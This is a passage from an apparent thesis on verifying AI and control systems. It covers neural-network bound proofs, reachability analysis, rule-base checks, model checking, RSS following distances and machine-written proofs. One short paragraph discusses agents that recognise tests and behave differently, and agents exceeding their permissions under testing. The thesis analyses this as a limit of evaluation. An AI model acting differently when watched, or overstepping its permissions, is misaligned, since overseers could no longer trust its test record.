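The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes ranges through the network instead of numbers. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does the second ReLU's output. Subtracting the second range from the first puts y between −2 and 1.

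This bound is correct but doesn't prove the property, because it allows y to be as high as 1. For y to equal 1, the first unit would have to output 1 while the second outputs 0. But the first unit outputs 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the second also outputs 1 for those inputs. The bound is too loose because interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they could vary independently, although both depend on the same inputs.

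A better method keeps track of the inputs. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing the first ReLU with that line gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − (x₁ + x₂) = 1/2 − x₁/2 − 3x₂/2,

which is at most 1/2. Specialists call this a linear relaxation. It has halved the gap but still not proved the property.

Splitting on the first unit completes the proof. Its input is either negative or not, and in each case the whole network reduces to a simple formula:

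- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first ReLU equals x₁ − x₂, so y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂, which is at most 0.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU equals 0, so y = −(x₁ + x₂), which is also at most 0.

The second unit needs no split, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 0.

The two-line proof shows that no input violates the property. Cutting the inputs into small squares and applying interval arithmetic to each would show less, because with squares of side s, the best upper bound it can give over the whole range is s. A million squares, 1,000 in each direction, would prove only that y is at most 0.001. A million random tests would find no violation, but by the 3/n rule they would show only that at most about three inputs in a million violate the property.

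### Why the work can double with every unit

A unit whose input can be positive or negative has two cases, so a network with k such units may have 2^k combinations to check. Twenty units give more than a million combinations, and 300 give a number with 91 digits. Practical tools avoid checking most of them by computing bounds first, splitting only the units that the bounds leave undecided, and closing a branch as soon as they have proved the property there. But they can't guarantee that enough branches will close early.

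Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, one of the best-known tools, in 2017. Such tools describe the network and the opposite of the desired property as a set of constraints, then search for an input that satisfies them all. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the search shows that none exists, the property holds. The same paper is usually cited for showing that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a quick method for every case would also quickly solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a quick method.

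The difficulty arises because a network can encode a logical formula. Let a, b and c each be 1 for true or 0 for false. The expression ReLU(c − a − b) is positive only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, the one combination that makes the clause "a or b or not c" false. A network can add up one such term for every clause of a long formula. For each variable x, it can also add the term x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive for anything in between. The total can then reach 0 exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. A method that could always quickly prove or refute the statement "the output of this network is above 0" could therefore also quickly decide whether any formula of this form can be satisfied.

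Verification that is hard in the worst case can still succeed on the networks engineers build, so its practical limits have to be found by testing. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compared tools on policies learned by trial and error, for tasks that included balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. The policies were plain ReLU networks that chose from a short list of actions. The comparison drew on methods from an international competition for verification tools, with results from 2023. Tools based on linear relaxation and careful splitting performed best as the number of properties grew, while exact solvers fell behind.

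Some tools are designed to map the whole set of inputs on which a policy chooses an unsafe action, which is more useful to a developer than a yes-or-no answer about whether the policy is safe. For a small network that helps aircraft avoid each other, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%, but it gives only statistical assurance, not proof. Many developers would accept that when deciding what data to collect next.

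These are small policies for simple tasks. Bensalem and colleagues found in 2023 that existing methods were limited either by the number of neurons or by the number of inputs that could vary at once. The second limit is as serious as the first for a network that takes camera images. Marzari and colleagues point out that the case-splitting used above doesn't carry over directly to the networks behind current language models, because these networks, called transformers, use operations that don't break down into straight-line pieces as ReLU does.

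The proof for the small network required a property to prove and a network small enough to analyse. It didn't require anyone to understand why the network has its form or what its designer intended. This suggests a different explanation for the difficulty of verification from the one in the first half of the thesis, which is that nobody wrote the policy down. For learned systems in practical use, the property is often missing, as the previous section described, and the network is usually too large. A large handwritten program could also have far too many branches to check, so the problem of size is not unique to learned systems.

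### From one decision to a whole run

Most mature tools prove properties of a single decision. For a given situation, they check whether any slight variation in the inputs could lead the policy to choose an unsafe action. In Marzari and colleagues' example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the property to prove is that it never chooses "forward" as long as sensor noise stays within given limits.

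This kind of robustness is useful, but the checker must already know the right action for the situation. A network may wrongly decide not to brake for a cyclist at dusk and still be robust, because it makes the same decision throughout the neighbourhood. Proofs for 10,000 recorded situations also cover only those situations and others very close to them.

In closed loop, a policy's own actions determine which situations come next, and small errors can grow. Suppose that a lane-keeping policy never adds more than 1 cm of sideways error in one step, and let e be the car's distance from the centre of the lane in centimetres. If the policy also removes a tenth of the existing offset at each step, the next offset is at most

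0.9e + 1.

A car within 10 cm of the centre then stays within 10 cm, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. This proves the bound for a drive of any length. If the policy instead lets the existing offset grow by 2% per step, the worst-case offset after each step is 1.02e + 1, and a car that starts at the centre can be more than 3 metres away after 100 steps. Both policies err by at most 1 cm per step, and a test comparing single decisions with a careful driver's could score them almost equally.

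Learned driving policies are prone to the second pattern. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that drive directly from sensor data, explains that a policy that drifts from its human teachers' behaviour enters situations that are rare in its training data, where it makes further errors. The survey considers closeness to recorded trajectories limited evidence of safe driving, because it often does not measure whether a car avoids collisions or recovers from its own mistakes.

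To prove something about a whole run, a tool starts with a set of possible positions and speeds and calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later. It repeats this until the end of the run. If none of these sets touches an obstacle, no run that starts in the first set can hit one. The calculated sets are nearly always larger than the true ones, for the same reason that interval arithmetic gave 1 instead of 0 in the small network. The excess can build up from step to step.

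*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) compared reachability analysis with testing. A small neural network steered a simulated drone along a planned path past an obstacle for 100 time steps. In a million random simulations, the drone hit the obstacle seven times. The calculated reachable sets overlapped the obstacle, which indicated a possible collision without any simulations.

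A tester who ran only 100,000 simulations would have had about an even chance of seeing no collisions. The tester would then have reported an upper limit of 3 in 100,000. That limit is consistent with the actual result of 7 in a million, but a test with no collisions can't show whether collisions are impossible or just very rare.

In this experiment, the evidence of real danger came from the seven simulated crashes rather than from reachability analysis. The calculated sets are too large, so even a perfectly safe drone could produce an overlap. Nath and colleagues describe the overlap as certifying the possibility of a violation, but on its own it means only that the calculation hasn't proved safety. In another of their examples, which used a learned planner with three layers of 256 units, the calculated sets grew without limit, although the simulated paths stayed close together.

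The researchers avoided verifying the large network because planners of this type often have millions of parameters, while proof tools for closed-loop control can handle only a few hundred neurons. They used the planner to suggest paths and trained a separate controller, with 16 units in several experiments, to follow them. They then calculated the reachable sets for each suggested path and kept only the paths whose sets stayed clear of obstacles and ended at the goal.

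For a drone moving in three dimensions, this took about 36 minutes for one path. In one test with a ground vehicle, a vision-language model suggested paths based on an image and a text instruction. The vehicle was safe in only 16% of 50 trials when it followed the suggested paths without this check, but it was provably safe from every starting point in the chosen set when it followed the verified ones.

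The proof depends on equations for the vehicle's motion, a limit on disturbances such as wind, and known positions for the obstacles. In the notation S ∥ E ⊨ Φ, a closed-loop proof about a learned policy S needs an environment model E that someone has written or fitted. A gust stronger than the assumed limit voids the guarantee, just as rain did for the engineer's brake. Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics. The stronger the claim to be proved about a learned system, the more it depends on the kind of assumption that the thesis associates with model-driven systems.

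Some methods use a certificate instead of following every step. A certificate is a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones, with a boundary that the policy can never push the system across. The 10 cm limit in the lane-keeping example is a very simple certificate. For complicated systems, developers often train a second network as the certificate, and then they have to verify that network too. Nath and colleagues tested a learned safety filter of this kind, whose training had enforced the condition only at sampled states, and just 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe.

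### Using a proof to shorten a test

Proof can reduce the testing needed. Suppose a proof rules out failure in situations that make up 99% of actual use. If the team then runs 3,000 tests in the other 1% without a failure, it can bound the failure rate there at about 1 in 1,000 and the overall rate at about 1 in 100,000. Testing alone would take 300,000 trials without a failure to reach the same overall bound. This reduction depends on the 99% figure, which is a claim about how people use the system and needs its own evidence.

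It also depends on the proof being right. Littlewood and Strigini warned that people and proof software both make mistakes, and that after an error is found in a proof, the true failure rate could still be very low or could be very high. They added that a proof is about a formal description of a product and its surroundings, but the product has to work in the real world. A few thousand tests on the finished car are a cheap precaution against both problems, even when the proof appears to make them unnecessary.

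### Systems that may recognise a test

Proofs of this kind are far out of reach for general-purpose AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers from written instructions, so checkers rely on testing. The 3/n bound then has an additional weakness. If an agent can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in the two, its test record is a sample of the wrong behaviour, and a larger sample doesn't help. This can happen even with well-designed test cases, since any detail that distinguishes them from real work could be enough. Failures are still informative. If a developer tests an agent before release and finds that it sometimes exceeds its permissions, the tests show that the learned policy departs from the intended one, whether or not the agent recognised them as tests. A clean result would be harder to interpret, because the developer would also need evidence that the agent behaves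 the same way when nobody is testing it.

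## Verifying a system built on an explicit model

A system built on an explicit model can go wrong in four ways, and engineers can check for them one at a time. The model may contradict itself or leave cases out. The solver, the procedure that draws conclusions from the model, may use a faulty method, or the code may implement a sound method incorrectly. Even without any of these faults, the system as a whole may behave in a way that breaks a requirement.

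Validation checks whether the model matches the real world. Iberraken and Adouane (2023), in *Safety of autonomous vehicles*, count modelling errors and simplifications among the main reasons why validating self-driving cars is complicated.

### Five rules for a brake

Many of the methods for checking a model's consistency come from work on expert systems. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) surveys these methods. Most of them search a rule base for anomalies, which are unusual patterns that may or may not be errors.

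Suppose that engineers replace the emergency brake's formula with rules. Sensors report the obstacle as near, at middle distance or far, the road as dry or wet, and whether the driver has floored the accelerator. The rules are:

1. If the obstacle is near, brake.
2. If the driver has floored the accelerator, don't brake.
3. If the obstacle is at middle distance and the road is wet, brake.
4. If the obstacle is far, don't brake.
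5. If the road is icy, brake unless the obstacle is far.

The sensors can report 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 different situations, few enough to list with the rules that apply to each.

| Obstacle and road | Accelerator not floored | Accelerator floored |
|---|---|---|
| Near, dry | brake (1) | conflict (1, 2) |
| Near, wet | brake (1) | conflict (1, 2) |
| Middle, dry | no rule | don't brake (2) |
| Middle, wet | brake (3) | conflict (2, 3) |
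| Far, dry | don't brake (4) | don't brake (2, 4) |
| Far, wet | don't brake (4) | don't brake (2, 4) |

Each rule looks sensible by itself, but the rules conflict in three situations and don't cover a fourth. Rule 5 can never apply because the road sensor reports only "dry" or "wet".

A program can find all these faults without any information about cars. It can't repair them, because someone has to decide whether the driver or the car should take priority when an obstacle is near. It also can't identify which anomalies are deliberate. A rule to brake when the obstacle is near and the road is wet would be redundant, since rule 1 already covers that case. O'Keefe and O'Leary note that developers often write such rules on purpose, for example because the more specific rule supports its conclusion with greater certainty.

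Some checks are very simple. If the name "new_cash_flow" appears 32 times in a rule base and "new_cash_flows" appears once, the second name may well be a typing error.

Many expert systems also attach numbers to their rules, and these can contradict each other in ways that are harder to see. If 80% of pneumonia patients have a fever, compared with 20% of other patients, then finding a fever multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and finding no fever multiplies them by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If one factor is above 1, the other must be below 1, because a symptom can't be evidence for a disease both when it is present and when it is absent. According to O'Keefe and O'Leary, a check of published systems against constraints like this found that almost all had either applied the method wrongly or used unusual weights.

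### The solver and the code

When rules conflict, the inference engine, the part of an expert system that applies the rules, determines whether the car brakes. If the engine obeys the first matching rule on the list, a car whose driver floors the accelerator still brakes when the obstacle is near, but not when it is at middle distance on a wet road. If the engine obeys the last matching rule, the same rules produce an absurd policy, in which the car brakes for an obstacle at middle distance on a wet road but not for a near one.

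Developers who buy a ready-made inference engine usually assume that it works. O'Keefe and O'Leary warn against this assumption for critical applications, and add that written specifications of what these engines do are rare.

A planner's answers are easier to check. A short program can step through each plan and confirm that every action is possible when it is taken and that the last one reaches the goal. Showing that the planner will find a plan whenever one exists requires a separate argument about its method.

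Numerical solvers are harder to verify because their answers are approximate even when they work as designed. Suppose the brake's computer simulates the stopping distance in steps of 0.1 s instead of using the formula. In each step it reduces the speed by 0.8 m/s and then adds the distance covered at the new speed. The simulation gives 24 metres for a car travelling at 20 m/s, whereas v²/(2a) gives 25. The equations are right and the program does what its author intended, but the 1-metre error uses up half of the 2-metre margin. At 40 m/s (144 km/h) the error is 2 metres, which uses up the whole margin. Smaller steps reduce the error, so someone has to work out how small they need to be.

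Checking the code means showing that the program carries out the chosen method. Engineers read the code, test it and sometimes prove it correct, as with any other software. A proof about the source code doesn't cover errors introduced by the compiler, which translates that code into machine instructions, so researchers have also proved some compilers correct.

### Exploring every state

A rule base can pass all these checks and still behave badly over time. Suppose that the brake's controller is always in one of three modes, and that at each step a sensor reports the road ahead as blocked or clear. The mode changes as follows:

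- From watching, the controller goes to braking if the road is blocked, and otherwise keeps watching.
- From braking, it keeps braking if the road is blocked, and goes to resetting if the road is clear.
- From resetting, it always goes to watching.

The requirement is that whenever the road is blocked, the controller is braking at the next step.

Model checking verifies a system by exploring every state it can reach. A state here combines one of three modes with one of two sensor readings, so there are six possible states. The model checker starts from "watching, clear", adds every state that can come next, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. It tests the requirement in each state and finds a violation in "resetting, blocked", because the controller's next mode is watching. It then prints the sequence of states that led there. The road was blocked, the car began to brake, the sensor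 lost the obstacle for one reading, and the obstacle reappeared while the controller was resetting.

A tester would have found this fault only if the sensor happened to lose an obstacle for exactly one reading. The engineer can fix it by changing one rule so that a blocked road takes the controller straight from resetting to braking. A second run of the model checker finds no violation in any state, for a drive of any length.

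Listing states like this works only if their number is finite, but a car's speed and distance can take any value. Theorem proving replaces the search with an argument. Let x be the distance to the obstacle and v the speed of a car that is braking with deceleration a, and consider the quantity

x − v²/(2a).

The distance x and the term v²/(2a) both shrink at the rate v, so the difference between them never changes. If it is 2 metres when the brakes take hold, it is still 2 metres when the car stops, which leaves the car 2 metres short of the obstacle. This argument covers every combination of speed and distance. Specialists call a property like this one, which stays true throughout a run, an invariant.

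For larger systems, engineers write the proof in an interactive theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. The program checks the proof automatically, but until recently people had to do most of the work of finding it.

### What a written model makes easier

All these checks rely on rules that state what their authors wanted. A reviewer can see the conflict between rules 1 and 2 because the intentions they state are incompatible. A trained network can't contain this kind of conflict or gap, since it gives exactly one output for every input. If half the recorded drivers thought the accelerator should override the brake and half didn't, training settles the disagreement one way or the other, and a reviewer can't find any sign of it in the network.

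The traceability of expert systems also helps developers with debugging, a key part of verification. *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions* (Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford, 2018) notes that early work on explanation distinguished "how" requests, which ask for a trace of the program's working, from "why" requests, which ask for a rationale.

Repairs to a rule base can be local too. To fill the gap in the table, the engineer can add a rule that the car should not brake when the obstacle is at middle distance and the road is dry. This rule applies in two situations, and in one of them rule 2 already gives the same answer. The engineer therefore knows that the repair changes the car's behaviour in exactly one of the twelve situations, whereas retraining a network could also change it in others.

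Control engineers can lose some of this traceability when they switch to learned controllers. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, examined 62 controllers built as block diagrams in Simulink, a widely used engineering program. Half were traditional and half were "AI-enabled", mostly trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase a reward. A traditional motor controller may contain a block that caps the commanded current, so a reviewer can see the limit and prove that the output never exceeds it. In the literature on learned controllers, developers usually impose such limits through training penalties, which leave no block to inspect.

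Blocks from the category that includes these limits appeared in 32% of the traditional controllers and 13% of the AI-enabled ones. The traditional controllers without such a block include all six that use model predictive control, which repeatedly predicts what will happen and picks the best command, and which normally handles limits inside its optimization. A missing block is therefore weak evidence of a missing limit. More worryingly, 13 surveyed practitioners rated such blocks slightly more essential in AI-enabled controllers than in traditional ones. A reviewer with that impression could easily assume that an AI-enabled controller has a protection it lacks.

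### Where written systems are still hard to verify

The brake controller had six states. Ten independent controllers like it have 6^10, or about 60 million, combined states, and twenty have more than 3 quadrillion. Adding a counter that runs from 0 to 999 multiplies any of these numbers by 1,000. Modern model checkers can often avoid listing states individually by using formulas that describe large sets of them, or by ignoring details that don't affect the property, but these methods are not guaranteed to work on a particular system.

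Rule bases have the same problem. O'Keefe and O'Leary report that KB-Reducer, a program that searches rule bases for contradictions and redundancy, took 40 seconds of computing time to analyse 30 rules and 10 hours, 900 times as long, to analyse 370. Today's computers would be much faster than those of the 1980s, but the number of combinations grows just as quickly. One remedy is to divide the rule base into parts that hardly affect each other. This works only if the developers built it that way or somebody reorganizes it.

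Some systems switch between modes while quantities such as speed and temperature vary continuously. No algorithm can decide for every such system whether it will reach an unsafe state. Roughly, this is because the digits of an exact quantity can serve as unlimited memory, which lets such a system imitate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. Verification tools for these systems restrict the equations they accept, calculate a set of states larger than the set the system can reach, or rely on a person to supply an invariant.

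O'Keefe and O'Leary consider it only marginally true that expert systems are easy to verify because people can read the rules. A small rule base may be easier to check than a large conventional program, but large rule bases have the same problems as other large software projects. Lydiard, in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, similarly attributes many of the difficulties to the system's complexity and how people develop it. Both accounts suggest that a written model helps most when the system is small or divides cleanly into parts.

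### The same control tasks, built both ways

Song et al. and Yusuf and Gaaloul compared traditional and learned controllers on the same tasks. Comparing a planner from one field with a neural network from another would show little, because the tasks differ.

In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021), Song, Lyu and colleagues collected nine simulated control systems, including cruise control, lane keeping, automatic parking and a chemical reactor. Each came with a traditional controller, and they trained replacements by reinforcement learning. They tested the controllers by falsification, an automated search for a run that violates a specification. If a requirement allows a pressure to stray at most 0.5 from its target, a run with a largest error of 0.3 has a margin of 0.2. The search tries inputs that reduce this margin, and a negative margin is a violation.

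Whether the traditional or the learned controllers did better depended on the system. In the chemical reactor, all four search methods found violations by the traditional controller in nearly every attempt and none by the three learned ones. In automatic parking, both learned controllers failed on the first simulation, while the traditional one never failed. For lane keeping, the search methods found violations by the traditional controller and by three of the four learned ones, and each method needed fewer simulations for those three than for the traditional one. They found no violations by the fourth learned controller.

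*Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) examines eight of these systems and tests three of them, which have eight requirements in total, with a falsification tool. According to the paper's text, the tool found that the traditional controllers violated seven requirements and the learned ones violated five, but a table in the paper gives eight and six. On average, the tool found a violation in 26.25 of 30 attempts against the traditional controllers and 18.25 of 30 against the learned ones. For a steam condenser, it took 0.2 seconds to find a violation by the traditional controller and an average of 73.9 seconds for the learned ones.

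Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that falsification is less effective on learned controllers, but a search also finds fewer violations when there are fewer to find. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing where the faults are, for instance by planting the same ones in both versions, which neither study did.

For example, Song and colleagues had already found that the condenser's traditional controller overshoots the target pressure, and all their search methods found a violation on the very first simulation. The 0.2 seconds is therefore probably just the time needed to simulate a bad controller once. Song and colleagues' methods never found a violation by the learned condenser controllers, whereas Yusuf and Gaaloul's tool found one in 24 to 29 of 30 attempts. The later study apparently used a stricter requirement, with a permitted band half as wide.

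The study also provides almost no evidence on whether planning with an explicit model makes faults easier to find. Five of its eight traditional controllers use model predictive control, which calculates with an explicit model of the system. But Yusuf and Gaaloul tested only three systems for faults because of the computing time involved, and none of those five controllers was among them. The traditional controllers they did test mostly correct errors with a formula and a few tuned numbers.

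### Counting blocks

Yusuf and Gaaloul also report that the learned versions had on average 25.7% more core blocks (blocks that contribute to the control logic) and 20.5% more connections than the traditional ones. The averages printed in their paper imply smaller increases, of about 21.5% and 13.8%. The difference varied widely between systems. The learned condenser had 89 core blocks and the traditional one 35, but the learned lane-keeping system had 86 and the traditional one 219.

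These counts are a poor measure of how hard a system is to verify. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) found that about 70% of the blocks in both kinds of controller were ports, interfaces and subsystems, which organize the diagram, while the control law itself took up very little space. Of the 31 AI-enabled controllers, 23 used the same standard wrapper, so a difference in average size could largely reflect that wrapper. Counts for the same system also differ between studies. Song and colleagues list 427 blocks for the traditional lane-keeping system, while Yusuf and Gaaloul list 604.

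A more basic problem with block counts is that a diagram can show a whole trained network as one block, whether it has ten units or ten million. For a proof, the important number is how many units could be either on or off within the inputs under study, which a block count doesn't include. In a traditional system, a single block may contain an optimizer that is harder to analyse than everything around it. Block counts are more useful for estimating the work of reviewing or rebuilding a diagram.

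### Proofs written by machines

The main burden of theorem proving has long been the human labour of writing proofs by hand, and *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to this labour. Language models have now started to do much of this work, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the leading models of late 2025 as having crossed a threshold in formal proof. The task suits them because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The theorem prover rejects wrong proofs, so nobody has to trust the language model that wrote them.

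*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used Claude Code, a programming agent, to prove part of a compiler correct. They gave it a template and general guidance, occasionally explained a piece of reasoning in plain language, and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the proof themselves. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs for more than thirty published algorithms, produced with a ten-step procedure that includes human review.

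The cost of proof can now be estimated in dollars. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates it for seL4, an operating-system kernel with a famous correctness proof, using one proving agent's average of $12.60 per problem. At that rate, language-model fees for seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals would come to between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. Another agent has proved 94% of the goals in a benchmark taken from verification projects. At that success rate, at least 4,200 of seL4's goals would need further attempts or a human expert. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) compares provers by how much they can prove on the same budget, and describes one that adjusts its effort to the state of the proof.

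Success on separate goals may not carry over to a whole system. *PROMISE* (2026) describes machine-assisted proof as still far from scaling to large projects, where thousands of results depend on one another. *Harnessing Code Agents* adds that existing benchmarks leave out programs that run at the same time and programs that change shared memory, which are two of the hardest parts of real software.

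Trained networks will probably benefit less from these advances. A person or a language model can often find a short argument that a written program is correct, because its author had a reason for each part. Nobody chose the individual weights of a large network for such reasons, so there may be no short argument to find. If so, easier proofs will widen the gap in how hard the two kinds of system are to verify.

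Automating proofs also leaves people to decide what to prove. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) notes that writing specifications and constructing proofs both take immense human effort, but it automates only the proofs. Compilers and textbook algorithms are favourable cases because experts largely agree on what counts as a correct result, whereas there is no such agreement about when a car should override its driver.

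A language model can also draft a specification, but a theorem prover cannot reject one that is precise but wrong. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* urges special care before letting AI write both the specification and the proof, and recommends reviewing specifications and testing them on many automatically generated inputs.

The five-rule brake shows how a specification can fail. Suppose a language model proposes the requirement "on an icy road, the car brakes for every near obstacle". The theorem prover accepts an easy proof of it, because the sensor never reports ice, so the requirement never applies. A reviewer who asks for one example of the car braking on ice will find the problem at once.

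## Finding and testing the assumptions in an explicit model

A theorem prover can't check whether a road allows 8 m/s² of braking. Someone has to notice what the model assumes about roads, then compare it with real ones. Modellers make many choices, and nearly all of them involve assumptions about the world.

### Kinds of modelling choice

The choices fall into roughly eight groups. A more elaborate emergency brake, with a planner that decides whether to brake or carry on, provides an example of each.

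| Choice | Example | Assumption it carries |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a state | The planner records a pedestrian's position and speed | It doesn't matter where the pedestrian is looking |
| What to leave out | The model has no slopes | Hills are too gentle to affect braking |
| Dynamics | Braking force stays constant until the car stops | Hot brakes work as well as cold ones |
| Human behaviour | The driver behind reacts within a second | That driver is paying attention |
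| Costs | A collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop | People would accept that ratio |
| Time horizon | The planner looks 1.5 s ahead | Later events don't affect what to do now |
| Discretisation | The planner updates every 0.1 s | Nothing important happens between updates |
| Parameter values | The road allows 8 m/s² | The road is dry and the tyres are good |

Reviewers probably check the parameter values most closely, because they can look those numbers up, but the other choices in a model can be just as harmful. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s plans only 1.5 seconds ahead, which is 45 metres at that speed. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 56 metres to stop, so it will hit a stationary obstacle that first appears in the plan at 45 metres at about 48 km/h, even if it brakes at once.

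The costs in the table are a matter of judgement. With these costs, a planner that minimizes expected cost brakes hard only when the probability of a collision is above 1 in 1,000, assuming that braking would prevent the collision. Track tests cannot show whether that threshold is right.

### How assumptions drop out of sight

Engineers make some assumptions without deciding to. For example, if a simulator's default setting is a dry road, an engineer who leaves it alone has assumed dry roads, and the design documents are unlikely to mention the assumption.

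Reusing earlier work has a similar effect. Suppose one team measured the 0.25 s brake delay on a small car, and another team copies the figure into the software for a delivery van. The second team knows the figure worked well before, but may never see the report that explains which vehicle it came from.

Tuning can hide an error by adding a second one that cancels it. Suppose the brakes deliver 7 m/s², but the model uses 8. On a test track, a car travelling at 20 m/s takes 33.6 metres to stop instead of the predicted 30. An engineer who trusts the braking figure raises the delay in the model from 0.25 s to 0.43 s, and the prediction then matches the test exactly. At 40 m/s, however, the car needs 124 metres and the tuned model predicts 117. This 7-metre error is far more than the 2-metre margin, and the successful test at 20 m/s makes it less likely that anyone will look for it.

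Finally, people quote a proof's conclusion without its premises. They say "the car provably never hits the vehicle in front" and leave out the four conditions, because the claim is shorter and more impressive without them.

### A safe following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, proposed a set of mathematical driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No car can rule out being hit by others, so the rules are meant to keep a car from ever causing an accident. They rely on assumed limits on what other drivers will do.

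The rule for following another car on a single lane considers a sudden stop. The car in front, travelling at v_f, brakes at no more than a_max. The car behind, travelling at v_r, takes a response time ρ to react and may accelerate at up to a_acc during that time. It then brakes at a_min or harder. The safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

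The proof relies on the front car braking harder than the rear one. If the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, so comparing the two stopping distances is enough. Induction extends this to a whole drive, as long as the rear car responds in this way each time the gap becomes unsafe.

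Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a_acc = 3, a_min = 4 and a_max = 8 m/s². The safe distance is then

15 + 0.4 + 124 − 56.3 ≈ 83 metres.

The table shows what happens when the parameters change. The last column gives the number of cars that could pass along one lane in an hour if each is 5 metres long and keeps exactly this distance.

| Braking behind, at least | Response time | Braking ahead, at most | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
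|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 83 m | 1,200 |
| 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 42 m | 2,300 |
| 4 m/s² | 1 s | 8 m/s² | 111 m | 900 |
| 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 10 m/s² | 94 m | 1,100 |
| 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | no limit | 139 m | 750 |

The same proof covers every row, so it can't help anyone choose between them. If developers assume their car can brake at 6 m/s² and it keeps a distance of 42 metres, but its tyres allow only 4 m/s², the worst case is a collision at about 65 km/h.

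Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters "induce assumptions" about other road users, and that the proof no longer holds if the car in front brakes harder than a_max. A very high a_max makes the rule safer but holds up traffic, so they want regulators to set the values.

Other premises are easier to miss. If a car runs into a lorry, it stops much faster than it could by braking, and only the last distance in the table, 139 metres, would give the car behind enough room to stop. The parameter names give a reader no reason to think of this.

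The requirement that a_min be smaller than a_max appears in the proof, but not in the definition of a safe distance or in the statement of the result. Suppose a developer expects her own car to brake at 8 m/s² and traffic ahead to brake at no more than 5 m/s², which is optimistic but plausible. With the other values unchanged, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, which would allow the cars to drive bumper to bumper. But the rear car needs a gap of about 3.7 metres, because it gains 1 metre on the car in front during its response time and another 2.7 metres before it slows to the same speed.

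An assumption can also change when a later paper restates a model. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) reproduces the formula but describes the acceleration term as the maximum acceleration of the front vehicle, whereas the original uses that of the rear vehicle. If the rear car can accelerate at 5 m/s² and the front car at 3 m/s², a developer who follows the later description will get 83 metres instead of 91.

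Formal verification at least forces people to write such premises down. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formally verifies RSS, treats cars moving in the same direction separately from cars moving towards each other. It explicitly assumes that a car can switch between these cases only by changing gear at a full stop. This is reasonable for ordinary driving, but a car that rolls backwards down a hill reverses direction without changing gear. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use that example to show that the driver behind isn't always to blame.

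### What IEEE 2846 asks developers to state

The IEEE 2846 standard, published in April 2022, concerns the limits that rules like RSS leave open. IEEE (2022) outlined it in a presentation three months earlier. For each of a set of common driving scenarios, the standard lists the kinds of behaviour by other road users that developers must make assumptions about:

- When the car follows another vehicle, they need a limit on how hard that vehicle may brake.
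- If there is also traffic behind, they need limits on how hard it may accelerate, how gently it may brake and how long it may take to respond.
- If a pedestrian is crossing, they need limits on the pedestrian's speed, rate of turning and response time.
- At a junction with a blocked view, they need similar limits for road users whom the car can't yet see.

The last item covers a gap in the proof for the engineer's simple brake. That proof assumed the obstacle would come into view in time. A developer who has to fill in a speed for a hidden pedestrian can't easily forget that one might be there.

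The presentation gives these limits as symbols rather than numbers. Developers should assume what is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. A literature review by the same working group found pedestrian speeds ranging from an average of about 1.5 m/s at crossings to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running. In three seconds, a pedestrian covers 5.4 metres walking at 1.8 m/s and 37 metres running at 12.4 m/s. A car that had to allow for someone running out at top speed from behind every parked van would have to drive very slowly through most towns.

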